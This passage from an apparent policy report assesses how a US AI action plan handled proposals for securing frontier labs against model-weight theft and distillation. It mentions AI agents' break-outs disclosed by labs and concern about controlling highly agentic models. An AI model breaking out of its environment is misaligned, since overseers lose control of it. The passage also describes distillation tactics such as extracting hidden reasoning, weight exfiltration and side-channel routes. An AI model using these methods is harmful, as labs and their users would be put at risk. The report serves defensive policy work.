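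The section has two weaknesses. It sets no deadline, although three sections later the same law gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the Chinese AI application DeepSeek from intelligence systems. It also lets the director of the NSA choose whom to share the guidance with and publish it "at unclassified or classified levels". Classified guidance could be more specific about real attacks, but a lab without cleared staff couldn't read it, so the missing action on clearances could do real damage here.

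The explanatory statement for the intelligence part of the law has an example of what more direct help might look like. In it, the committees told the FBI to assess the counterintelligence risks to commercial spaceports and send the result to the leadership of every licensed spaceport, all within 60 days. The public statement has no similar instruction for AI labs, but there may be one in the classified annex, where the committees put many of their instructions.

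### Federal guidance after the plan

The NSA was advising companies on AI security before the plan. In April 2024 it recommended encrypting model weights and keeping the keys in special hardware, as IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024) reported. That advice was for organizations that deploy AI systems, and most of the agency's later guidance has had a similar audience. In March 2026 the agency issued guidance on risks in the AI supply chain, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. At the end of April the NSA (2026) joined Australian and other agencies in advising on the careful adoption of AI agents. In May it advised on securing a protocol that connects AI models to other software, according to Jamison's *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (2026).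 All three are useful to a bank, a hospital, or a lab as a user of AI, but none is mainly about stopping a foreign state from stealing a frontier model.

The remit of the NSA's AI security staff partly explains this. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's aim as the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A lab that sells to the military may fall within that aim, and the centre also says it wants to work with industry more widely. Its definition of AI security includes protecting models and training data from theft, so its work could reasonably include helping the labs. The centre got its new name after President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

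In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, published voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents. These are closer to the labs' own work, but according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they deal with incidents that the agents cause, not theft.

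IAPS was evidently not satisfied with progress. In the spring of 2026, most of a year after the plan, it again asked the White House for stronger protection of model weights, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. The request followed reports on the hacking skills of Mythos Preview.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

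The agencies have been much more active against distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors who do it without permission, by opening accounts with a lab, sending its model a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers.

Distillation uses only the output that a lab sells to every customer, so the copier never has to break into a server. Measures that protect weights from theft, such as isolated storage and limits on outgoing data, therefore do nothing against it. The copier gets less than it would by stealing the weights, because it only imitates the model's behaviour, and it still needs a model of its own to start from and has to pay for the training.

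Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending its Claude model 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not be more than a busy paying customer would send, so a lab that checked accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models. Both companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in the outcome.

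The government backed them on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. He accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He did not name any companies. The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, The Next Web reported.

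A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of these attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. The plan's action relies entirely on the labs' own defences, whereas the bill would let the government penalize copiers. That is an advantage against distillation, because a lab can't cut off access to its models without turning away customers.

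By early September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA had gone further with a joint advisory. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, it names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as having copied capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe grey-market resellers, which they call "transfer stations", that let the companies get around the labs' ban on users in China and buy subscriptions in bulk. They also describe tricks for making a model reveal its hidden reasoning, which is more valuable training material than an answer alone.

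This advisory is the closest match to the action among everything the agencies have published since the plan. Agencies from both the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security took part, and it advises frontier labs on protecting themselves. But the reports contain nothing connecting it to the plan, and the commercial dispute with China would probably have led to something similar anyway.

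None of Anthropic's eight requests on lab security mentions distillation either, nor do the threats that IFP and IAPS listed when they argued for better protection. According to the agencies, the copying had already begun when the submitters were writing in March 2025. Anthropic came closest by asking to exchange observations of malicious use, which would include a flood of fraudulent accounts. The submitters were mainly concerned with spies getting inside the labs, but the first big case to reach the government involved people who had signed up as customers.

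The agencies recommended three immediate steps to the labs. The first is to watch for odd accounts, such as a personal subscription with as much traffic as a whole company. The second is to slightly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, which makes them less useful as training data. This could work well if the lab's suspicions are right, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers. The third is for model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share information. A copier who spreads questions over several services may look like an ordinary customer on each, and the companies can see the whole campaign only by comparing their records.

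## Sharing threat intelligence with the labs

The agencies shared their September 2026 advisory on distillation with the labs by publishing it, which meant attackers could read it too. The advisory described copying that had begun almost two years earlier. Several submitters had asked for private channels that would warn a lab while it could still stop the attack.

### How a warning reaches a company

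A warning that starts in an intelligence agency goes through four stages.

1. An agency collects the information. It might intercept the hackers' messages, get into a server they use or hear from an allied service. What it learns is often incomplete. It may know only that stolen files are arriving at a certain internet address, and its analysts then have to work out which company lost them.
2. The agency puts the information into a form it can share. It can remove the classified details and release the rest, or keep them and show the report only to people at the company who have security clearances.
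3. Somebody delivers the warning, often the FBI or CISA. It has to reach a person who believes it and has the authority to act.
4. The company searches its systems and reports back. It may find the hackers' software or a stolen password, and the agency can use these to warn other targets.

Warnings tend to fail partly because the agency must first remove secret details, which takes time and may leave little more than a list of internet addresses that the hackers can easily replace. Companies also hold back from reporting to the agency, because admitting a breach can lead to lawsuits, attention from regulators and bad publicity.

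There is some recent evidence of this reluctance. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force, a group of presidential advisers, was still discussing how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. OpenAI and other AI firms had also disclosed break-outs by their own AI agents, often weeks or months late. Those were accidents, not thefts, but companies that delay disclosing accidents will probably do the same with thefts.

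### What the submitters proposed

Anthropic wanted two channels for sharing threat warnings between the frontier labs and the intelligence community, one classified and one unclassified. It modeled them on information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which organizations in one sector, such as banks or electricity companies, exchange warnings about attacks. Members report what they see, and the center's analysts remove the names and send the warning to the other members. The resemblance is loose, because an ISAC mainly connects companies with each other, while Anthropic wanted to connect them with intelligence agencies.

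The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) went further and proposed a pilot, modeled on two existing programs, in which the government would help monitor the labs' networks. In the Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), electricity companies volunteer to install devices at the edge of their networks. These send traffic data to government analysts, who compare it with what the agencies know about foreign hackers, including classified information. CyberSentry, which CISA runs, similarly monitors the networks of critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. Both programs let the government look for attackers without telling the company exactly what it is looking for, so officials have less need to declassify information first.

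If the pilot worked, IAPS wanted to extend it to other companies that provide advanced computing. IAPS didn't discuss privacy, which is a bigger problem for a lab than for a power company because traffic at the edge of a lab's network includes customers' requests. A pilot could avoid much of this problem by covering only the servers that hold model weights and research.

IAPS also asked for classified briefings for AI developers, and suggested copying an Office of the Director of National Intelligence program for critical infrastructure. It wanted the intelligence agencies to prioritize finding out which states were targeting AI companies and how.

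The other submitters, including OpenAI and Google, were less specific. The Frontier Model Forum asked the government to keep coordinating its national security agencies "to facilitate information-sharing", but this request appeared in a passage about testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

Anthropic also wanted the labs and intelligence agencies to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities together with partners from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It wanted the agencies to make tracking rivals' AI development a top priority, to give the government early warning of foreign advances and help it enforce export controls.

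Lab researchers can judge the implications of foreign results, including unpublished ones that intelligence agencies uncover. But the labs compete with foreign developers for customers. American officials have long maintained that their agencies do not spy to give American companies a commercial advantage, but a lab researcher who had read intelligence on DeepSeek's training methods could hardly forget it on returning to work. Anthropic did not say how it would deal with this conflict.

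### What the plan contains

The plan covers these subjects under three headings, none of which is the one on protecting AI developers.

| Request | Closest action in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified channel for warnings to labs | An AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure sectors | Adopted with a different scope |
| Classified channel or briefings for labs | None | Left out |
| Monitoring pilot like CRISP or CyberSentry | None | Left out |
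| Critical infrastructure sector for AI and advanced computing | None | Left out |
| Top priority for intelligence on rival AI | Prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Adopted |
| Joint monitoring of rivals with labs and Five Eyes partners | The same action, for federal bodies only | Adopted with a different scope |
| Priority for intelligence on attacks against AI companies | None | Left out |
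| AI flaws in the national vulnerability catalogues | Pass known AI vulnerabilities to companies | Adopted with a different scope |

The White House wants the Department of Homeland Security to set up the AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The center should promote the sharing of AI security information and intelligence "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". These include energy, banking and health care, but AI is not an official sector. The plan's reasoning for the center also focuses on infrastructure owners, many of whom have little money for security. Labs could still take part, but the plan does not name them among the companies the center should protect.

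The action on rival AI is closer to what Anthropic wanted. It calls on the intelligence community to "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, in collaboration with the Department of Energy, CAISI and two White House bodies. "Prioritize" is weaker than "top priority", and how the agencies rank their priorities is secret, so outsiders can't check what changed. The action doesn't say who should receive the intelligence, but all the participants it names are in the government.

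The plan therefore has the agencies find out what rivals are building, but includes no matching action to find out whom those rivals are attacking. Information about attacks would be more useful for lab security. A lab that knows its Chinese competitors are six months behind can estimate roughly what a theft would be worth to them, but it can't use that knowledge to block an attack.

IAPS asked CISA to adapt the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program to AI or build a new program, and NIST to adapt its National Vulnerability Database. The CVE program assigns a number to each publicly known software vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), and the database adds details such as its severity. AI flaws fit this system badly. A typical entry concerns particular versions of a program, which the maker can fix with an update. But a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety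 rules may work on several companies' models, and there may be no reliable fix.

The White House asked federal agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with companies, using "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms". Another action encourages responsible sharing of information about these vulnerabilities as part of carrying out an earlier executive order on cybersecurity. Both could get more information to the labs, but the information would stay in the catalogues that IAPS thought needed changing.

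### One warning, four designs

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign state's hackers are inside a frontier lab's network and have reached the weights of its best model. The hackers are copying the two-terabyte file at 100 megabits per second to avoid attention, so the theft takes about 44 hours. If the warning takes two days to reach the lab, the hackers will already have the weights, although the lab can still protect its next model.

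Without any new arrangement, the NSA would probably pass the warning to the FBI, which would call the lab. If nobody at the lab has a clearance, the NSA first has to approve an unclassified version that the FBI can read over the phone. Agencies can do this quickly in an emergency, but the resulting warning may be as vague as "check your outgoing traffic".

Under Anthropic's proposed classified channel, a cleared member of a lab's security team would read the whole message, including which server the hackers control. The lab would disconnect that server within hours, without telling most of its staff why. It would report its findings through the same channel, and the other labs would get the hackers' addresses and tools through the unclassified one. This works only if someone with a clearance is on duty and has a secure place to read the message. A lab whose nearest approved room is in a government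 building across town could lose half a day.

IAPS's monitoring pilot helps most when the NSA doesn't know who the victim is. If the intercepted message contains only the address of a server abroad, analysts can search every participating lab's traffic records for it to see which lab is losing data, when the copying began and whether another lab is also a victim. They might have noticed the theft before the NSA intercepted anything. But someone still has to tell the lab, and the pilot could easily miss hackers who send the files through a popular cloud service that the lab itself uses.

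Under IAPS's new sector, the Department of Homeland Security would be responsible for helping the AI industry and would know whom to call at each company. It could also send people to help remove the hackers. The designation would not by itself make the warning faster or more detailed, so it would work best combined with one of the other designs.

The plan's AI-ISAC is badly suited to making the first call to warn a lab about an intruder. It is meant to share information with many organizations, and telling all of them about the intrusion could alert the hackers and would certainly embarrass the lab. The FBI would still have to make that call. The AI-ISAC would mainly protect the lab's customers. A few days later, it could tell hospitals and banks that use the lab's models to check whether the hackers had got into their accounts.

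All four designs assume that an agency will notice the attack, but a dishonest employee who copies files inside the building may never send a message that the NSA could intercept.

### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The AI-ISAC had apparently still not opened by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan came out. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, according to senior CISA official Nick Andersen, agencies were reviewing a draft memo on how to set it up. He said the government was considering a couple of options but gave no date. Andersen was speaking before July 2026, when CISA replaced an older framework for its meetings with industry, because he described the replacement as still in preparation.

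It is therefore unclear whom the center will serve and who will pay for it. If it charges fees, as most ISACs do, the large labs could easily afford them, but a small water utility might not. Cybersecurity Dive thought AI companies would probably use the center to exchange threat information and brief the government, which would then alert other businesses. In that case the labs would be members, but they would supply warnings more than receive them.

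Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group" later. Part of such a group already exists in the Frontier Model Forum, which brings six large developers together in workstreams that aim at "shared understandings of relevant threat models" and of ways to reduce the risks. Its members can compare how attackers might get at their models, but the forum's submission does not describe a system for sending alerts about attacks in progress.

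ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for meetings with industry, has a broader membership than its predecessor. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of councils that will advise the Department of Homeland Security and share information on threats. Andersen had said that the framework would give a voice to operators without a clear place under the old rules. These operators might include AI labs.

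The government has moved much faster on sharing information about software flaws that AI systems discover. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for these flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of Defense run it, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, and companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle probably moved faster than the AI-ISAC in large part because it came from an executive order with a deadline, while the AI-ISAC is an action in the plan and has produced a draft memo.

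Gold Eagle handles the flood of reports that new AI models produce when they search software for weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the system checks incoming reports and sorts out duplicates. Qualifying reports become cases in the platform CISA already uses to manage the disclosure of flaws. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first, according to a White House official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

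In Gold Eagle, the labs mostly help others. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes an exchange between leading AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals, banks and energy networks. Labs run much of the same software as these providers, so they benefit when someone fixes it. But a lab will not learn from Gold Eagle that a foreign state is in its network. The White House also declined to name the companies taking part, so it is hard to say which labs belong.

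At the November meeting of the President's AI task force, its vice chair Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Ten days earlier, Geller (2026) had reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force, and that experts thought the group could stumble without it. Its absence matters for the AI-ISAC because CISA is the part of Homeland Security that has been working on it.

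Meanwhile, outsiders keep proposing new bodies. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers normally bring together analysts from several agencies to combine what they know. The think tank CNAS (2025) had already called the status quo insufficient, because technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and the government is "playing catch-up". That is a reason for information to flow from the labs to the agencies as well as the other way.

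### The campaign for a new sector

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and a federal agency is responsible for each. IAPS proposed adding a sector for AI and advanced computing that would cover AI developers, large cloud companies and chip manufacturers. The White House left this out of the plan, but the idea has since gained support. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also made a submission, published a report calling for an AI sector led by CISA that would include model weights and the designs of frontier models.

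Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, writes that a designation can bring a sector real-time threat intelligence made for it, help after an attack, cybersecurity software and access to federal monitoring systems, often free of charge. It also affects how agencies divide their limited resources. The main argument for designating AI is that an attack on a few widely used models can spread into many industries. Iranian drone strikes on some of Amazon's data centres have made the physical side of the risk easier to imagine.

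Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to have this protection one day, possibly through an existing sector such as information technology. That would be simpler than creating a new sector. He said the space and cloud industries have also asked for their own sectors, and he predicted a bureaucratic fight over which agency would lead on AI. The Commerce and Treasury departments have both been prominent in AI policy under Trump, and Gold Eagle already gives the Treasury a claim to that role.

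CISA may also lack the staff to take on the labs as a ninth sector. It already looks after eight, and Andersen said it was working to fill its depleted ranks. Without more people, it would have less help to give each sector, and that help is what makes the designation worth having. The monitoring pilot might be a better use of the same staff, because it would start with a few companies and could stop if it did not work.

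### A law that keeps expiring

Whichever design the government chooses, a lab needs some legal protection when it shares information. Since 2015 companies have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main provisions. Companies can share information about cyber threats with each other without breaking antitrust law. They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes or for passing on personal information related to a threat. Shared information is exempt from freedom of information requests and keeps its trade secret protection, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

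Labs have particular reasons to care about several of these protections. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are direct competitors, so their lawyers will worry about antitrust whenever the companies exchange information. Evidence of an attack may contain a lot of customer data, and a report on stolen research could reveal the research.

The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", so it protects only part of what Anthropic wanted to share. The address of a hacker's server clearly qualifies. A record of someone asking a model for help with a biological weapon probably doesn't, because it is not evidence of a cyberattack. The thousands of fraudulent accounts used to copy models through distillation are a borderline case.

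Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the hackers in the United States and shared what they learned with 80 other countries. Wiley Rein is a law firm that advises companies on these matters, so it has an interest in praising the law, though the FBI praised the cooperation too. The law helped after the hackers had got in, which is also when the labs would need it most.

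Congress first passed the law for ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025, leaving companies without its protection for about six weeks until Congress revived it in November. It expired again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and Congress then restored it retroactively until the end of September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported another extension as part of a temporary funding bill. Labs can still share information during a lapse, but their lawyers may want to review each report first, and in the example of the 44-hour theft, even one day of review would take up more than half of that time.

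Industry groups warned House leaders in July 2026 that Gold Eagle was "fundamentally at risk" without the law. Most members of Congress seem to agree that the law should continue. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. He will accept a long renewal only with a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

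The House bypassed him by putting a renewal through 2035 into its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes the section, which would also define AI in the law and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the section in the final bill. A real-time requirement would help the labs even without an AI-ISAC, but the rules on classified information would still apply, so the shortage of people with clearances would remain.

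The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, when government funding also runs out. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards one large bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Republicans and Democrats were still negotiating over the defence bill, disagreeing mainly over whether to cut off money for the war with Iran.

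## Security standards and protected data centres

Anthropic, IFP and IAPS also wanted the government to help secure the data centres themselves, through standards, hardware research and a test cluster run by the Defense Department. Their reason was that warnings about attacks help a lab only if its defences hold long enough for someone to act on them. The plan has a section on high-security data centres, but the ones it describes are for the military and the intelligence agencies.

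### Why a training cluster is hard to guard

IFP's submission explained why it is difficult for a lab to copy the methods governments have used for decades to protect classified computers. Classified data centres restrict who gets in and what gets out, but they do not need to be especially large or fast. An AI cluster, which is thousands of chips wired together to work as one computer, is optimized for performance, and its owner loses money whenever a security measure slows it down.

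The size of these clusters makes them hard to close off. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, write that new AI data centres are far larger than even the fastest conventional supercomputers, and that their hardware fails daily or even hourly. A single failure can halt a training run that takes weeks. Technicians have to replace the broken parts, so they are constantly at work next to the chips that hold the weights.

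Training software regularly saves the model's current state, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A 60-day run that saves every hour would write 1,440 checkpoints, and the last few would be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. FAI compared the most widely used security standards with how training clusters work and found that the standards contain too little about protecting checkpoints.

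The network between the chips poses a different problem. During training, each chip works on a share of the data, and the chips exchange results many thousands of times so that they all adjust the weights in the same way. Most of this traffic stays inside the cluster, while ordinary security tools mainly watch what crosses its boundary, so a hacker who gets past the boundary meets few further checks. According to FAI, the network between the chips lacks the points where a company would normally inspect traffic, and tools built for office networks may not cope with the volume.

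Hackers can also get in through the small separate processor in each server that lets administrators restart the machine, change its startup settings and install low-level software remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this processor works independently of the server's operating system, so security software on that system may not detect an intruder. FAI adds that a break-in on the management network can spread across the whole cluster.

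Many clusters have more than one user. If a cloud company rents the same machines to several customers and fails to clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what is left there. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which the users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either of them. FAI looked only at data centres with a single owner and a single user, and concluded that existing standards fit even these simpler sites badly.

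Security teams also find it harder to respond to an attack on a training cluster. They can disconnect a suspicious office computer and investigate, but disconnecting part of a cluster may stop the entire training run, at great expense. A team that is only fairly sure of an intrusion therefore has a reason to wait.

### What the submitters asked for

Anthropic asked the White House to direct NIST to write standards for cyber and physical security at the clusters that train and run AI models, and separate standards for confidential computing. It did not say how strong an attacker the cluster standards should withstand. Anthropic also asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security might be needed for "highly agentic models", which act on their own for long periods. The study would also cover control of these models, so part of the concern is what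 the models themselves might do.

IAPS was more specific about the attackers. It wanted NIST standards for model weights equivalent to SL4 and SL5, the two levels on RAND's scale meant to withstand states, and further standards for algorithms and training data. It also wanted the government to prioritize research on the technologies those levels require. OSTP would list the critical ones in the yearly memorandum that tells agencies what research to fund, then work with the funders on roadmaps with technical milestones, timelines and resource needs.

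IFP's pilot SL4 cluster would have been used to test access controls, monitoring and red-teaming, and to develop AI applications for national security. These uses conflict somewhat, because an agency that relies on a cluster for real work will be reluctant to let people attack it. But the Defense Department would probably be more willing to pay for a cluster it could also use.

A standard is most useful when its writers know which measures work, but in March 2025 nobody had run a training cluster at SL4, let alone SL5. An SL5 standard written then would have been largely a list of goals. Such a list can still help chip makers and builders, who need to know years ahead what their customers will want. IFP's pilot would have provided the missing experience, though slowly and at only one site. The three organizations' proposals work best together, with a standard giving manufacturers early goals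 and the pilot's results used to correct those goals.

### How confidential computing protects weights

A lab can easily encrypt model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Anyone who controls the computer can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

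1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where nobody can read it.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs the fingerprint with its key. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The lab's own server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software that the lab has approved. If they match, the server sends the key that unlocks the weights.
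4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area, a "trusted execution environment", that the rest of the machine can't read. It encrypts anything that leaves this area.

A hacker who takes over the server or a dishonest employee of the cloud company gets only encrypted data. A lab can therefore keep its weights in another company's data centre with much less need to trust the staff.

The protection is harder to maintain across more chips, and IFP judged it not yet ready for a whole cluster. Each chip in a cluster has to prove its identity before it receives any part of the model, because a chip admitted without a proper check can pass on whatever it receives. The links between racks have to carry encrypted data without slowing the training run. Parts fail often, so replacement chips also have to join the protected group while training continues.

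A year later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the commercial products, including in single machines. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor can expose the AI chip too. The makers also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

The last gap is that software can leak data even when the lab has approved every part of it. For example, a lab might approve one operation that copies numbers within the chip's memory and another that sends finished answers to the user. An attacker who runs them in the wrong order might send out weights instead of answers. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, checks the sequence of tasks as well as the code, and it doesn't require the lab to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the lab could restrict its chips to fixed bundles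 of operations that it has verified cannot leak data. Labs could do this without the manufacturer's help, but it would complicate their own engineering.

These gaps are the best argument for the standard Anthropic wanted. Each manufacturer decides which attacks its product should resist, and a lab that wants protection against more attacks has little influence on its own. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that labs can't influence a chip's design afterwards. A NIST standard would have given manufacturers one set of requirements early on. The plan includes no action on confidential computing.

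### Tampering and leaking signals

IFP described the leading chips as very vulnerable to "invasive physical attacks", in which someone with access to the hardware opens it and reads data directly from the circuits. An attacker can sometimes work out the data without opening the equipment, by recording the electromagnetic signals a working chip gives off, which vary with the numbers it is processing. These side-channel attacks could leak both model weights and customers' data.

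IFP proposed a prize for enclosures that resist or react to tampering, for instance by erasing cryptographic keys when someone opens the enclosure. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, or its microelectronics programme would run the competition, with some funding from industry. The enclosures would have to protect the chips without significantly slowing them. This is difficult because the chips need powerful cooling and frequent repairs, and a sealed enclosure hinders both.

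IFP wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a publicly subsidized consortium, to have its members agree on fixes for weaknesses in the design of AI systems and to make the patents widely accessible. Another proposal was for NIST to collect existing security standards for AI hardware and look for gaps.

The plan contains none of this. It gives DARPA a new AI programme, but one that covers interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control and robustness. After the plan came out, Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher at IAPS, said DARPA urgently needed to fund research on hardware and supply chain security if the government's own data centres were to resist the strongest states. He was right that the White House had set the goal without the research to reach it. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still ranks protecting weights against top-tier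 adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. It recommends developing hardware that keeps custody of the weights where trusted execution environments are not enough, such as at highly sensitive national security sites.

### Which cluster the plan reaches

The White House calls for data centre standards because it expects that the government will probably use AI with some of its most sensitive data. The data centres "where these models are deployed" must therefore withstand attacks by states. The Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, would lead the work on the standards. A second action under the same heading encourages agencies to adopt classified computing for AI, without naming a lead agency.

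The word "deployed" limits how much the standards would help the labs, because a lab trains a model in one place and a government agency may later run a copy in another.

| | The lab's training cluster | The agency's classified cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Making new models | Running a finished one |
| What it holds | Checkpoints, training data and research code | A copy of the weights, and government secrets |
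| Size | As large as the lab can afford | Large enough for the agency's users |
| Who can get near it | Researchers, technicians, often a cloud company's staff | Mostly people with clearances |
| Covered by the plan's standards | No | Yes |

The new standards for intelligence agencies' clusters don't protect the lab's own copy of a model. A foreign spy who wants the weights would target the lab instead, and could get the model earlier that way, along with the research behind it. The standards do protect the agencies' own documents and the questions their analysts ask, which the White House said it was worried about, but Anthropic, IFP and IAPS mainly wanted to protect the model.

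The arrangement also leaves the agency exposed to sabotage, because a model tampered with during training would still be compromised when the agency ran it in a secure data centre. Anderson-Samways suggested that companies supplying AI to the military should use the secure data centres for training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) as well as for deployment. This could be read as covering only the versions that a lab adapts for the military, or as requiring any lab that sells to the Defense Department to train its main models in secure data centres. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced contracts with the department by then. The broader requirement would improve lab security far more than anything in the plan, but at enormous cost to the labs.

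One action in the plan's section on faster permits does affect private AI data centres. The White House wants to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI development, and to build the computing systems themselves on American products. This could stop a rival from planting a weakness in the equipment, but it doesn't address stolen passwords or dishonest employees.

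| Request | Closest action in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards for training and inference clusters (Anthropic) | Standards for military and intelligence data centres | Adopted with a different scope |
| SL4 and SL5 standards for weights, algorithms and data (IAPS) | The same action | Adopted with a different scope |
| Pilot SL4 cluster (IFP) | The same action | Adopted with a different scope |
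| Standards for confidential computing (Anthropic) | None | Left out |
| Study of security for highly agentic models (Anthropic) | None | Left out |
| Research to reach SL4 and SL5 (IAPS) | None on hardware | Left out |
| Prize for tamper-resistant enclosures, shared hardware fixes (IFP) | None | Left out |

### Could government standards spread to the labs?

Two days after the plan came out, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) welcomed its standards for military and intelligence data centres, but added that "private sector frontier AI labs also need such protections". It considered most of the labs unprepared for threats from the most capable states.

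The best reply is that standards written for the government usually spread beyond it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls. NIST wrote it for federal systems, but contractors now have to follow it for certain government work. The firm says NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade. A lab that builds one cluster to the government's standard also gains staff and suppliers who know how to build another.

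There is already some evidence from lab security that the technical rules in government standards transfer fairly well to private companies. RAND based its 2026 controls for SL3 on a NIST catalogue, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 standard as a list of changes to SP 800-53. For the buildings, they adapted the intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold top-level secrets. Their version replaces "classified information" with the models and secrets that need SL5 protection, and government clearances with company vetting levels. The company's own security chief approves the site, so the independent inspection does not carry over.

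The reply has other weaknesses. FAI's main finding was that good standards fail when applied to a kind of computing they were not written for. A standard for clusters that run finished models could fail for training clusters in the same way, because it might barely cover checkpoints or data exchange among thousands of chips. Agencies could also classify the standard's most useful parts. Publishing a standard does not change the incentives that IFP described.

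Labs might also doubt that the expense is urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But a competent intelligence service would try to keep its theft secret, and a lab might never detect it. The report also says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. A lab that starts only after the first confirmed theft will go without that protection for those years.

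### NIST's first draft

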